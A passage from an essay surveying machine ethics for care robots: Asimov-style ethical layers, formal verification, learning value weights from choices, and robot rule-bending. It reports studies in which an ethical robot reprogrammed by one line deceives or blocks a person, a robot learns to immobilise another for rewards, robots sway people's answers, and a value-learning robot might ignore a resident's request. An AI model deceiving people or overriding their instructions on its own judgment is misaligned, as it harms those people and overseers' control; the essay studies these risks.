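| 4 | Walks to A and orders the blue robot to B | A | Intercept: at least 0.92. Go to B: 0.08 | Intercepted, then went to B |

Vanderelst and Winfield show five runs of each experiment, and the robot behaved as the laws require. In the second experiment, it walked into danger because the order had removed the robot's own safety from the total score. Both options then scored the same, so the layer did not interfere. The 2017 version instead scores obedience separately, and the robots behaved the same way. In the third experiment, the blue robot, which was protecting the red robot, came closer to the dangerous table than the red robot did.

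The same code produced all four behaviours. The experimenters changed only the starting goals, the orders and the label on the tables. So a fixed set of values, combined with different beliefs and orders, was enough to produce different, sensible actions, at least where someone had already supplied the options and the predictions were easy.

The tests were very easy. The red robot, which played the human, was programmed to walk in a straight line at about 3 cm a second, while the blue robot could manage 8. A real person would have passed the table before the blue robot had taken many steps. The score also leaves out the red robot's goals, except for having its orders followed. The blue robot would block the red robot's way even if the red robot had a good reason to go to table A and knew the risk. A resident who decides to cross a wet kitchen floor to turn off the stove would probably not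 want a robot with these values to block the way.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the layer could handle at least one real task, reminding a patient to take her medicine. They borrow a rule from the machine ethics researchers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. The robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set thresholds. A health worker or a database would supply the estimates of benefit and harm. The rule seems feasible and would be easy to read, but whoever sets the thresholds and estimates would decide most cases before the robot meets the patient.

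### Ranking values in order instead of adding them up

A total such as 1.08 doesn't show which value produced it. Partly for this reason, Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and a fourth author extend the ethical layer in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They keep each measurement separate and compare them in a fixed order.

Their decision module is a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a program that stores beliefs about the world, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). It also has rules for what to do given certain beliefs and goals. Such programs often run the first rule that applies, but Bremner and colleagues wrote a Python library in which a rule can compare all the available tasks and pick the best. Their robot needed beliefs and rules but no desires, because the module only has to choose among tasks that other parts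 of the robot generate.

The module first compares two tasks by how far each would leave the human from danger. If both distances are above a threshold, which was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments, the tasks count as equally good, and the module next compares how well each carries out the human's order. Then it compares the danger to the robot itself. An optional fourth rule breaks any remaining tie by the robot's walking distance or waiting time.

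The same method would work for the medicine robot. Suppose it compares wellbeing first, treats any rating of at least 0.5 as good enough, and chooses the option with the highest autonomy rating among those that pass. In the invented ratings used earlier, reporting the missed dose has a wellbeing rating of 0.9, reminding the resident again has 0.6, and logging has 0.2. Logging fails, so the robot reminds the resident, because reminding has a higher autonomy rating (0.6) than reporting (0.1). If the designer raises the threshold to 0.7, only reporting passes. If she lowers it to 0.1, all three pass and the robot logs the missed dose, because logging has the highest autonomy rating.

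A single threshold therefore largely serves the purpose of a value weight in a sum, and it's easier to discuss with a nurse. People can argue about how much risk is acceptable more readily than about whether autonomy deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. The disadvantage is that, with the threshold at 0.5, an option rated 0.49 for wellbeing loses to one rated 0.51, however much better it is for the resident's autonomy. The threshold also isn't a hard limit, because if every option falls below it, the module picks the least bad one and the robot carries it out.

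Bremner and colleagues also use a planner, which adds three points where the robot could intercept the human if every task the controller suggests would leave her too close to danger. The robot can therefore act when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, without constantly considering every possible movement. The planner uses a rule of thumb written for this arena, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't generalise well.

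The last addition is an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores the robot's options, measurements, beliefs and comparisons, each with a timestamp. The record of one rescue, for example, shows that two interception points would keep the human far enough from danger, and that the robot chose the one safer for itself. An investigator could use such a record to tell a bad value from a false belief.

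In that rescue, the blue robot reached the red one from the side because its predictions of walking times were inaccurate. It kept replanning, so the interception still worked. When Bremner and colleagues turned on a rule that favours a longer wait at the meeting point, the blue robot arrived in the red robot's path, but it stopped the red robot much closer to the dangerous table.

### What the proof covers

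The ordered rule allowed Bremner and colleagues to verify the decision module formally. They used *model checking*, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every situation that a model of the software can reach. They translated the decision module into such a model and wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. The first property is that the robot chooses a task that puts the human in significant danger only when the alternative would put her in more danger.

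When the module had two tasks to choose from, the checker confirmed each property in under a minute, after exploring 1,192 states. With three tasks, it hadn't finished after a week, and Bremner and colleagues stopped it. The checker was trying every combination of inputs, including impossible ones in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 than task 3, and task 3 than task 1. No task is best in such a circle, so the module chooses nothing. The team therefore added the assumption that comparisons are never circular. The checker then confirmed each of the three properties in about 64 to 76 hours, exploring 1.7 million states.

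Bremner and colleagues consider it sufficient to check three tasks because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments, the module compared five tasks because the two tables were still on the list. Although the checker didn't test five tasks, the proof probably extends to that case, since the module compares tasks two at a time and the comparisons don't form cycles.

The proof covers only the step from beliefs to choice. It takes the measured distances and predicted paths as given, and the sideways interception shows that such predictions can be wrong even in an almost empty arena. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that, in an unpredictable world, verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons but not that it always does the right thing. For example, a verified medicine robot might never ignore a missed dose that it believes to be dangerous, but it would still ignore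 a dangerous one if its database listed the wrong drug.

### Learning the order from judged cases

Asimov's stories supplied the order of values in these experiments. A care robot needs an order that people can defend, and the Andersons looked for one in the judgments of ethicists. They used four duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm to her, promote her welfare and distribute resources fairly. Which duty comes first can change from case to case.

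According to Bremner and colleagues, the Andersons' GenEth system finds the principle behind these changes with *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. Ethicists provide the examples by judging cases. People can read the resulting principle, and the robot can use it to explain its decisions.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each response to a refused medicine gets a score from −2 to 2 for preventing harm. For a heart drug, reporting the refusal scores 2 and accepting it scores −2, a difference of 4, and the ethicists choose reporting. For a vitamin, reporting scores 1 and accepting scores 0, a difference of 1, and they choose accepting. The learning program could then propose a rule that the robot should report a refusal if reporting scores at least *n* points higher than accepting. At each step, the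 robot would score its options again and use the rule to rank them.

The two cases don't determine *n*, which could be 2, 3 or 4. If a missed blood-pressure tablet gives a difference of 3, a robot with *n* = 2 will report it and a robot with *n* = 4 won't, although both are consistent with everything the ethicists said. More cases would narrow the range. Someone reading the rule could at least notice the gap and ask the ethicists about blood-pressure tablets, whereas a similar gap inside a neural network might stay hidden until the robot acted on it.

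Vanderelst and Winfield see their work as complementary to the Andersons', since it enforces rules that someone else has established. But they don't regard the four duties as a fundamental advance over Asimov's laws, because designers could reorder the laws for each case too. This is true of the duties alone, but the judged cases are an advance because they give a reason for choosing one order over another. A more practical weakness is that the Andersons' system has no simulator, so it can only react to the current situation.

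*The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) proposes VirtuosA, an architecture meant to let a robot learn from example without any written principle. It draws on virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character more than on particular acts. Its seven components include ones for habitual action, deliberation, emotion and long-term reward. Each component has a weight that sets how much it influences the robot's attention, and the weight changes with how often that component's suggestions lead to action.

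In one example, set on a building site represented by a 9 by 9 grid, a robot discovers that it can earn rewards faster by immobilising another robot and taking its supplies. A mentor robot then demonstrates helping, and the first robot gradually learns to help instead. This method might teach behaviour that nobody could write down in full. But people could no longer look up why the robot helps, or tell whether it has learned to help everyone or only robots that look like the one in the demonstration.

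### Values built in at design time

Most robots have no module that reasons about values. Their designers express values through choices such as how fast the robot moves and how much room it leaves people, and the robot carries out those choices without representing the reasons for them. For the Delft thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) followed this process inside a commercial robotics company that was developing a navigation module for the TIAGo, a mobile robot made by PAL Robotics. The robot would carry supplies or waste along corridors shared with patients and staff.

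Landuyt used care-centred value sensitive design, a method that starts from the practice of care and from values such as attentiveness and responsiveness. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups meant different things by the same values. Landuyt calls this a semantic gap and addressed it with a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints. Responsiveness, for instance, might become a limit on jerk, which is how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes. Engineers can measure jerk, but a robot that moves smoothly can still fail to respond to someone who is trying to get its attention.

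The second barrier was that the method goes from describing a robot to evaluating it and leaves out the months of programming in between. During those months, the defaults in standard software can replace the agreed values. A navigation program written to minimise travel time will put speed ahead of approachability unless someone changes its objective. Standard simulators often make people invisible to the robot's simulated sensors, so engineers may not be able to test whether the robot is considerate. Landuyt's remedy was to add the development phase to the method and record technical trade-offs as ethical decisions.

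The third barrier is the most serious for a robot with built-in values. Landuyt asked 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, to compare the robot's behaviour in different care settings, and they judged identical behaviour differently in each. Landuyt gives the example of an efficient robot that seems competent in a hospital and rude in a care home. The study covered one robot at one company, so it can't establish how common the problem is. If it is common, no single set of weights chosen in the factory will suit every setting, and someone has to be able to change them after the robot arrives.

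### The same robot turned against the person

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield themselves raised the main objection to explicit ethical reasoning. They imagine a woman trying to guess which cup hides a ball in a swindler's shell game. Her robot, Walter, uses X-ray vision to point out the right cup. Walter can do this only because it predicts her choice, knows that she wants to win and expects her to follow its advice.

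Vanderelst and Winfield acted out the game with their two NAO robots, using two marked positions on the floor in place of the cups. The blue robot knew which position was correct. Each second, it considered going to either position, pointing to either one, or doing nothing. One line of code determined how it used the scores for the human (*q*ₕ) and for itself (*q*ₑ).

| Quantity the robot maximises | If the human heads for the right position | If the human heads for the wrong position |
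|---|---|---|
| *q*ₕ (ethical) | Does nothing | Points to the right position, and the human goes there |
| *q*ₑ (competitive) | Goes there itself and blocks the human | Goes to the right position itself and lets the human lose |
| −*q*ₕ (aggressive) | Points to the wrong position, and the human goes there | Does nothing |

The robots behaved this way in three runs of each condition. The result follows from the formulas, and Vanderelst and Winfield call it "hardly surprising". The experiment made deception easy because the red robot always went where the blue one pointed, whereas a person who lost twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it.

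In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield support ethical robots but say that engineering can't prevent their misuse, so society needs laws and oversight. Their conclusion in the published 2018 version is harsher: the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts" about giving safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, ethical decision making at all, even with strong oversight. They worry about manufacturers who exploit their customers, users or technicians who choose bad settings, and above all hackers. A hacker can misuse any robot, but they argue that explicit ethics makes this easier because a few rules then control the robot's behaviour.

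A good reply to this argument is that Walter is dangerous because it can predict people, an ability many robots need anyway. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk whether or not it has an ethical layer. Removing the layer would remove the ethical check but still leave an attacker the same predictions to exploit. The original argument is stronger for a robot that would model people's wishes and weaknesses only in order to be ethical, because its designer could avoid the risk by leaving the model out.

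Keeping a robot's values in a few rules also makes them easier to defend. An engineer can inspect one line of code, protect it against changes and test it again after every update. If someone reversed the first comparison in Bremner and colleagues' decision module, so that the robot favoured actions that left the human nearer to danger, the model checker would report that the first property had failed. A reversed preference spread over thousands of learned weights would be much harder to find. Checking doesn't help if an attacker changes the code afterwards, and Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption or a secure server would stop a determined attacker.

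Vanderelst and Winfield's advice on settings is harder to accept. They say the best protection against bad settings is to fix the robot's ethics in its code so that users cannot adjust them. In 2016, however, they had listed adaptability among the advantages of a separate ethical layer, because different users might prefer different settings. Landuyt's evaluations suggest that this earlier view was right, at least for care robots. Fixed settings would remove one risk but make the robot unsuitable for many of the places where people want to use it.

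A compromise would be to fix and verify the order of the values and let each care home set the thresholds within limits. Without those limits, a proof like Bremner and colleagues' would not make the robot safe, because their checker used only the results of comparisons, not the distances being compared. If someone set the threshold for danger to the human at zero metres, no position would count as dangerous. The robot would let her walk up to the table, and all three proofs would still hold.

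## How can a robot learn what a person values?

A robot whose value weights can change after it arrives needs a source for the new weights. The resident could set them herself, but Osman and d'Inverno expected most users to find this kind of work too demanding. So researchers have tried to infer the weights from what a person does. The robot observes a choice, calculates which weights would have made that choice likely, and updates its estimate. This can work very well in simulations, where the simulated people choose exactly as the robot assumes, but real people forget things, hold mistaken beliefs and respond to the robot itself.

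### From a choice to a weight

The standard model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that a person chooses action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β × U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × U(*a*′)).

U(*a*) is the action's utility to her, given her value weights, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The number β measures how consistently she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she almost always chooses the best action.

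Suppose that the medicine robot offers a resident her tablets and considers two hypotheses. If she puts autonomy first, refusing is worth 0.85 more to her than accepting. If she puts wellbeing first, it is worth 0.85 less. With β = 1, the formula gives her a 0.7 probability of refusing under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of what she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If both hypotheses start at 0.5 and she refuses, the probability of "autonomy first" becomes

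0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

A second refusal raises it to about 0.84. If she accepts the tablets on the third evening, it falls back to 0.70.

The result depends heavily on the assumed β. With β = 2, a single refusal would shift the robot's estimate about as far as two did before, so a robot that overestimates how consistent people are will draw firm conclusions from one bad evening. The calculation also treats the second refusal as independent evidence, although she may have refused both times because the same tablets made her feel sick.

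In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first learns what each value means in a particular setting from experts who compare pairs of examples. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight she gives each value.

They illustrate the second part with a driver who has two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability will take the highway, because its total of −5.4 is better than the city route's −5.6. If she always takes the route with the better total, her choice shows only that efficiency has less than about 73% of the weight, so an observer who concludes that she puts sustainability first could be wrong.

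More choices should narrow the range, and they did in one simulation. Simulated firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving as many people as possible, and the program estimated their weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. The program was less accurate for simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

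Faster roads in this network also tended to save fuel, so the program could wrongly shift weight from efficiency to sustainability and still produce the same routes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes imitating a person, which doesn't require knowing her true preferences, from uses where the inferred preferences have to be right. A robot with the wrong weights could copy this driver perfectly in Shanghai but choose badly for her in a city where the fast roads waste fuel.

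These tests were also favourable to the program. It used each simulated person's complete decision rule instead of a limited sample of choices, and the decisions did follow a weighted sum. To learn what the values meant, it used 10,000 compared pairs in the firefighting case and 7,000 in the driving case, far more than a household could supply.

### Do people benefit when a robot adopts their weights?

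Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with a search task. A person searches a town site by site for armed attackers. At each site, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the person decides. The vehicle prevents injury but takes extra time. The robot has to learn *w*, the weight the person gives to health, and gives time the remaining 1 − *w*. Health and time are goals within one task here, so they are closer to preferences than to lasting values, but a robot could learn the weights of lasting values in the same way.

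In the simulation, an injury and a use of the vehicle each subtract 10 points before weighting. A robot that considers only the current site should therefore recommend the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above (1 − *w*)/*w*. The same formula determined when the medicine robot should stop reporting a missed dose. At *w* = 0.7, the threshold is about 43%. At *w* = 0.5 or below, the robot never has a reason to recommend the vehicle.

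The simulated person's trust is a number between 0 and 1. It rises when the robot's advice turns out at least as well as the alternative, judged by her own weights, and falls when it turns out worse. She follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust, and otherwise chooses by the standard model.

When the simulation paired a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, trust could end up very low. Trust fell further when each site had a 70% chance of a threat than when it had a 30% chance. At low risk, even a robot with the wrong weights could keep the person's trust.

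Bhat and colleagues then compared a robot whose health weight stayed at 0.5 with an adaptive robot that used its latest estimate of the person's health weight. Results did not clearly differ for people whose own health weight was below 0.5, because these people didn't want the vehicle and the fixed robot didn't recommend it. People with a higher health weight lost trust in the fixed robot but kept trusting the adaptive one, which learned their preference.

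Matching weights didn't always produce trust, though. Trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The robot based its advice on what might happen, but the person judged that advice by the outcome. If a site turned out to be empty, the vehicle had only wasted her time.

In the user study, 24 students at the University of Michigan played a video-game version of the task. Each mission had 40 sites, 23 of them with threats. A student who met a threat without the vehicle lost 5 points of health, and using the vehicle took about 15 seconds. Every student played three missions, each with a different robot, without knowing which was which. The non-learner assumed that the student shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict her trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive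 learner adopted the weights it had learned.

| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Times the student chose the recommended action (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
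| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences were statistically significant in every row except the last. The non-adaptive learner also estimated the students' weights, but the students trusted it barely more than the robot that learned nothing. Learning what someone wants seems to increase their trust only if the robot changes its advice as a result.

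Team performance combined the health and time left at the end, using the weights each student had stated before the mission. Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance hardly varied because students usually had enough information to decide for themselves. If so, the adaptive robot earned trust largely by recommending what they would have done anyway. A rehabilitation robot, however, has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against her long-term health. If it learned to set only the exercises she would have chosen herself, she might like it, but it might not help her recover.

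In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat and colleagues report another experiment, with 30 students, in which learning started from a good estimate based on earlier participants. Average trust was almost the same for all three robots, between 0.71 and 0.73. Students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34 out of 7), perhaps because the learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. The robots' own fixed weights were probably better in this experiment too, since even the non-learner earned far more trust than it did in the other one.

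Sensible starting weights may therefore make learning unnecessary when people want much the same thing. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that such weights would be harder to find for a more varied population than students at one university. The robots also had only one weight to learn and two actions to recommend.

### Corrections, requests and conversation

A resident can also teach a robot by physically correcting it. If she pushes its arm away from her face while it is bringing her a glass of water, the robot can assume that she prefers the new path to the old one and apply the standard model to the two paths. But the robot can't tell from the push whether she disliked the closeness, the speed or the risk of a spill.

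A person's corrections also depend on what she thinks the robot already knows. Bhat and colleagues describe earlier work in which a person corrected a group of robots while updating her idea of what they had learned. Someone deliberately teaching may exaggerate or choose an especially clear example. A robot that expects this can learn faster, but it could also mistake an ordinary movement for a lesson.

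Robots can also learn from requests. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks a person does alone with the tasks she asks a robot to do. A vision-language model rates each household task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and memory. A simple statistical model uses these ratings to estimate how likely she is to want help with a new task. When she makes a vague request, the system scores each possible task on how well it fits the situation and her recent history, then multiplies that score by the estimate for the task.

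In the tests, the system received videos of a user and eight clear requests before she said "help me with the laundry." If she had previously asked for help with high shelves, it most often suggested taking a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer. If she had asked for help with bending, it suggested picking up a sock. At least one of its top two suggestions was suitable in 9 of 10 trials for one of the three histories tested, and in all 10 for the other two. Without the preference estimate, neither suggestion involved the right kind of help in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials. Generating the options took about a minute on average. Aliasghari and Nejat haven't yet tested whether the suggestions match what users mean.

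The system learns which help someone wants without learning why. One resident may button her own cardigan because it's easy, and another because she is determined to stay independent. The system would correctly predict that neither wants help. But if their hands got worse, the first would probably welcome an offer of help and the second might resent it.

A robot can learn some of the missing reasons through conversation. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes emotional value among the things a household robot may need to learn about someone's belongings, along with ownership, placement and routines. A robot could learn where a chipped cup belongs by looking at the shelf, but the owner would probably have to explain that the cup was her mother's.

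Language models can also help interpret ordinary choices. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the example of Carol, who has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without knowing what Alice likes. A program that combined a language model with Bayesian inference estimated Alice's preferences from what she ate and which options she had. It gave a 37% probability to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while the baseline without this inference gave them 5%.

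*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) points out that personalised robots often learn about someone without her direct input. For *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme held focus groups in which 17 people from northern Italy designed home robots that understand their users' values. Most of their 12 designs had built-in rules that the robot could not break, such as not harming people. Two groups wanted to teach the robot other values directly, by voice, and one suggested that it could also infer them from its sensors.

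Seven of the designs had access to sensors around the home, but the participants largely agreed that third parties should never see the data. They also expected the robot to avoid certain rooms, either because someone had told it to or because it had learned their habits. But a robot can learn habits only by collecting the kind of information they wanted to protect. Processing it inside the home, as they suggested, would help with part of the problem.

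Participants in Abbo and Belpaeme's study most feared that the robot would break its rules and hurt someone. They were largely unaware that a robot's ordinary behaviour might conflict with their values. People who don't expect such a conflict may not look for it, so a robot shouldn't take a lack of complaints as approval. The oldest participant was 29, however, and care home residents might have quite different concerns.

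### Telling values from beliefs

When the resident refuses her tablets, she may value her independence highly, or she may value her health but think the tablets are useless. The program in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) allows for both explanations by calculating how undesirable each action would be in the situation the person believes she is in. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer her goals and beliefs together.

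Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the resident has mistaken her heart medicine for a vitamin. If she puts autonomy first, she refuses the tablet with a probability of 0.7 whatever she believes it is. If she puts wellbeing first, she refuses it with a probability of 0.3 if she knows what it is, but 0.7 if she thinks it's a vitamin. One refusal raises the robot's estimate of the probability that she puts autonomy first from 0.50 to only 0.58. Further refusals raise it by less and less, and never above two thirds. A resident who puts wellbeing first but thinks the tablet is a vitamin would refuse just as often, so watching her for a year wouldn't settle which value she puts first.

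Telling her what the tablet does would help much more. If she understands and still refuses, the probability of "autonomy first" rises from 0.58 to 0.77.

People sometimes reveal their beliefs by looking for information. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) uses a standard test in which a hungry student can't see which food truck is parked behind a wall. If she walks far enough to look and then turns back, she was probably hoping for a different truck. From a single snapshot of such a scene, the paper's program inferred that the student had seen a Lebanese truck and that her favourite food was Mexican. A resident who reads the leaflet for her tablets before refusing them gives a robot similar evidence.

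Considering every possible belief takes a lot of computing. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) represents a belief by distributing a fixed number of units of confidence among the possible states of the world. With four units, there are 35 possible beliefs about four states and 715 about ten, and the program must combine each with every possible goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) avoids this by assuming that the person knows the true state of the world. In the medicine case, a robot that made this assumption would treat every refusal as informed.

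A robot can also misread what people want if it ignores their relationships. If two friends share several dishes at a restaurant, a standard model infers that each wanted to try them all. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds another possible explanation, that the friends shared because they are close. Similarly, a resident who takes her tablets only when her daughter visits may be showing how she feels about her daughter.

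### When people act against their values

The standard model treats a person's mistakes as random, but some have a regular cause. A resident who cares about her health may forget her tablets every evening because she falls asleep in front of the television. If the robot's sensor can't distinguish forgetting from refusing, ten missed doses will wrongly raise the robot's confidence in "autonomy first" from 50% to 99.98%, and each further missed dose will raise it more.

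According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the relationship between preferences and behaviour. This fits Bardi and Schwartz's finding that some values, including security and benevolence, are only marginally related to everyday behaviour. A designer could add forgetting as a third hypothesis, but it would also predict the missed doses, so the robot would still have to ask her.

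A robot that has learned someone's values could in principle protect her from her own mistakes. Bhat and colleagues describe another team's simulations, in which a robot did better by following its estimate of an irrational person's preferences than by obeying her orders. But the benefit depends on how accurate the estimate is. After forgetting ten doses, the resident might ask the robot to start reporting missed doses to a nurse. A robot that was almost certain that she put autonomy first could treat her request as a mistake and ignore it.

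### When the robot influences the person

When a robot learns a person's values while advising her, its advice influences the choices it learns from. Bhat and colleagues' model corrects for this by including her trust in the robot. Suppose the resident's trust is 0.8 and the robot recommends the tablets. The probability that she takes them is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 if she puts wellbeing first and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if she puts autonomy first. If she takes them, the probability of "wellbeing first" rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, because she would probably have followed the advice anyway. If she refuses, the probability of "autonomy first" rises to 0.70, the same as it would without trust.

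This correction requires a good estimate of her trust. The students reported their trust after every site, but a resident is unlikely to adjust a slider after every pill.

The robot must also separate her behaviour from the effects of its own. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a method for inferring a person's goal from her actions and instructions, and warns that an assistant shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence of what she wants. If the robot fetches a glass of water, the glass on the table doesn't show that she was thirsty. Indirect effects are harder to exclude. If the robot concludes that she dislikes reminders, it may stop giving them. She then misses more doses, and the robot becomes more certain that it was right, unless a designer has limited how far its weights can move.

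Robots can also change the answers people give to questions about values. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) had 17 students and researchers at Ghent University choose which of two words better described a set of pictures representing a value. The team had used an earlier survey to select 21 sets for which both words fitted about equally well. After each choice, two Furhat robots, which have a humanoid head with a projected face, announced their answers. Participants could then keep or change their original choices.

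Between rounds, the robots described other pictures in different styles. One mentioned only visible details, such as the pastel colours in a picture of a man hugging a girl. The "value-aware" robot spoke about parenthood and how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you. Both followed scripts, so neither learned the participant's values. Still, 82.4% of participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, and on average they rated it more loyal.

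Participants changed their answers in 22.73% of the trials in which both robots disagreed with them (15 of 66, judging by the reported percentages). They also took longer to decide then than when only one robot disagreed. They changed 2.83% of their answers when only the value-aware robot disagreed and 1.02% when only the other robot did, but this difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment gives no good evidence that talking about values makes a robot more persuasive, but it suggests that two robots together can sway people.

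The questions had no right answer, so the participants lost nothing by changing their answers, and they might have been less willing to change their minds about their own medicine. There were also few participants, and they worked or studied in the building where the experiment took place. Still, a robot that learned only from the final answers would have recorded some of its own opinions as theirs. It could reduce this problem by asking for a person's opinion before giving its own and learning from that first answer, although the answer may still reflect what the robot said in earlier conversations.

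## How far may a robot's values shift?

When a robot's advice influences the choices it learns from, its estimate of a resident's values can drift away from what she actually values. Designers can limit this drift by giving the robot a short list of approved characters, letting people adjust the settings that govern when it breaks its rules, keeping a value's weight above a minimum, or calculating a weight large enough to guarantee that one value comes first. But limits on the numbers inside a robot may restrict its behaviour much less than they seem to.

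### A menu of approved characters

The simplest approach is to write a few characters in advance and let the robot switch between them. In *Making social robots adaptable and to some extent educable by a marketplace*, Reitelshöfer, Merz and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that contains several characters, each a separate program with its own way of dealing with people. In their airport example, a transport robot shows staff a quick professional interface but gives explanations to passengers who have never used a robot. Users in care homes also differ. In preliminary workshops with the robot Pepper, caregivers liked talking to it, while older residents had trouble making out what it said.

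The robot chooses a character for each encounter. It rates the person from 1 to 5 on a few traits, such as age and familiarity with robots. Each character has its own scores on these traits, which describe the people it suits. The robot adds up the differences between the person's scores and each character's, then runs the character with the smallest total. Suppose a woman scores 5 for age and 1 for familiarity. A patient character with scores of 4 and 2 has a total difference of 2, and a brisk one with scores of 2 and 5 has a total of 7, so the robot runs the patient one.

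Afterwards, she gives feedback about whom the character suits, and the character's numbers move part of the way towards her answer. In one simulation, three characters started with identical numbers, which moved a fifth of the way each time. After ten encounters, the robot always chose the right character. In this test, the feedback was always correct and the robot never misjudged whom it was dealing with. Reitelshöfer and colleagues say the system still needs experiments with real people and robots.

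The numbers describe people and situations, but a designer could also give each character its own value weights. Feedback would then affect when the robot uses each character but not what that character does, so an engineer could inspect the full list of characters before the robot arrives. For the medicine robot, one character might report a missed dose, another might remind the resident again, and a third might only log it.

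Approving each character separately isn't enough, though. The character that only logs missed doses may suit the retired pharmacist, but feedback could gradually lead a robot to adopt it with someone who has dementia. The designer has to either approve characters for particular people or include only those that would be tolerable for anyone. The second option is safer but may leave a rather dull list.

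### Settings that let a robot bend its rules

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, by Ramanayake and Nallur, describes a robot that people can adjust more finely. The alternative is to write a separate rule book for each place, which takes a lot of work. The paper cites an estimate that adapting a driverless car to one region would take nearly 200 rules, arranged in a few different orders.

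Ramanayake and Nallur's medicine robot has only two rules. It must not disobey the user's instructions, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take her medicine. The robot can break a rule if an expert's judgments of similar cases support doing so and if breaking it fits the robot's character. They call this *pro-social rule bending*.

The robot first checks each possible action against the rules. Logging the missed dose without reporting it breaks the second rule, for example. It then scores each action for autonomy and wellbeing. The autonomy scores are fixed:

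| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only logs the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Follows up with another reminder | −0.1 times the number of follow-ups |
| Reports her or disobeys her | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains her | −1 |

The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses she has missed in a row. Under the published formula, logging a first missed dose without reporting it scores about −0.5 for a painkiller, −0.8 for a blood-pressure medicine and close to −1 for insulin. Reporting it gets the same number with a positive sign, so reporting scores higher when staying silent would be worse.

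Next, the robot looks up the three most similar cases in a store of judgments supplied by an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years of experience. Each judgment records whether the expert found the action acceptable and which value they had in mind. If the expert's opinion agrees with the rules, the robot follows the rules. Its character settings determine what it does only if the two disagree.

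There are three settings, one each for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. Suppose the expert accepts logging for the sake of the resident's autonomy, although the rule requires a report. Logging then has to pass three tests, where *C* is the setting for the value concerned and *r* is the setting for risk:

- Its autonomy score must be at least (10 − *C*)/10.
- Its wellbeing score must be at least (*C* − 10)/10.
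- Its risk must be no more than (e^(*r*/4.17) − 1)/10.

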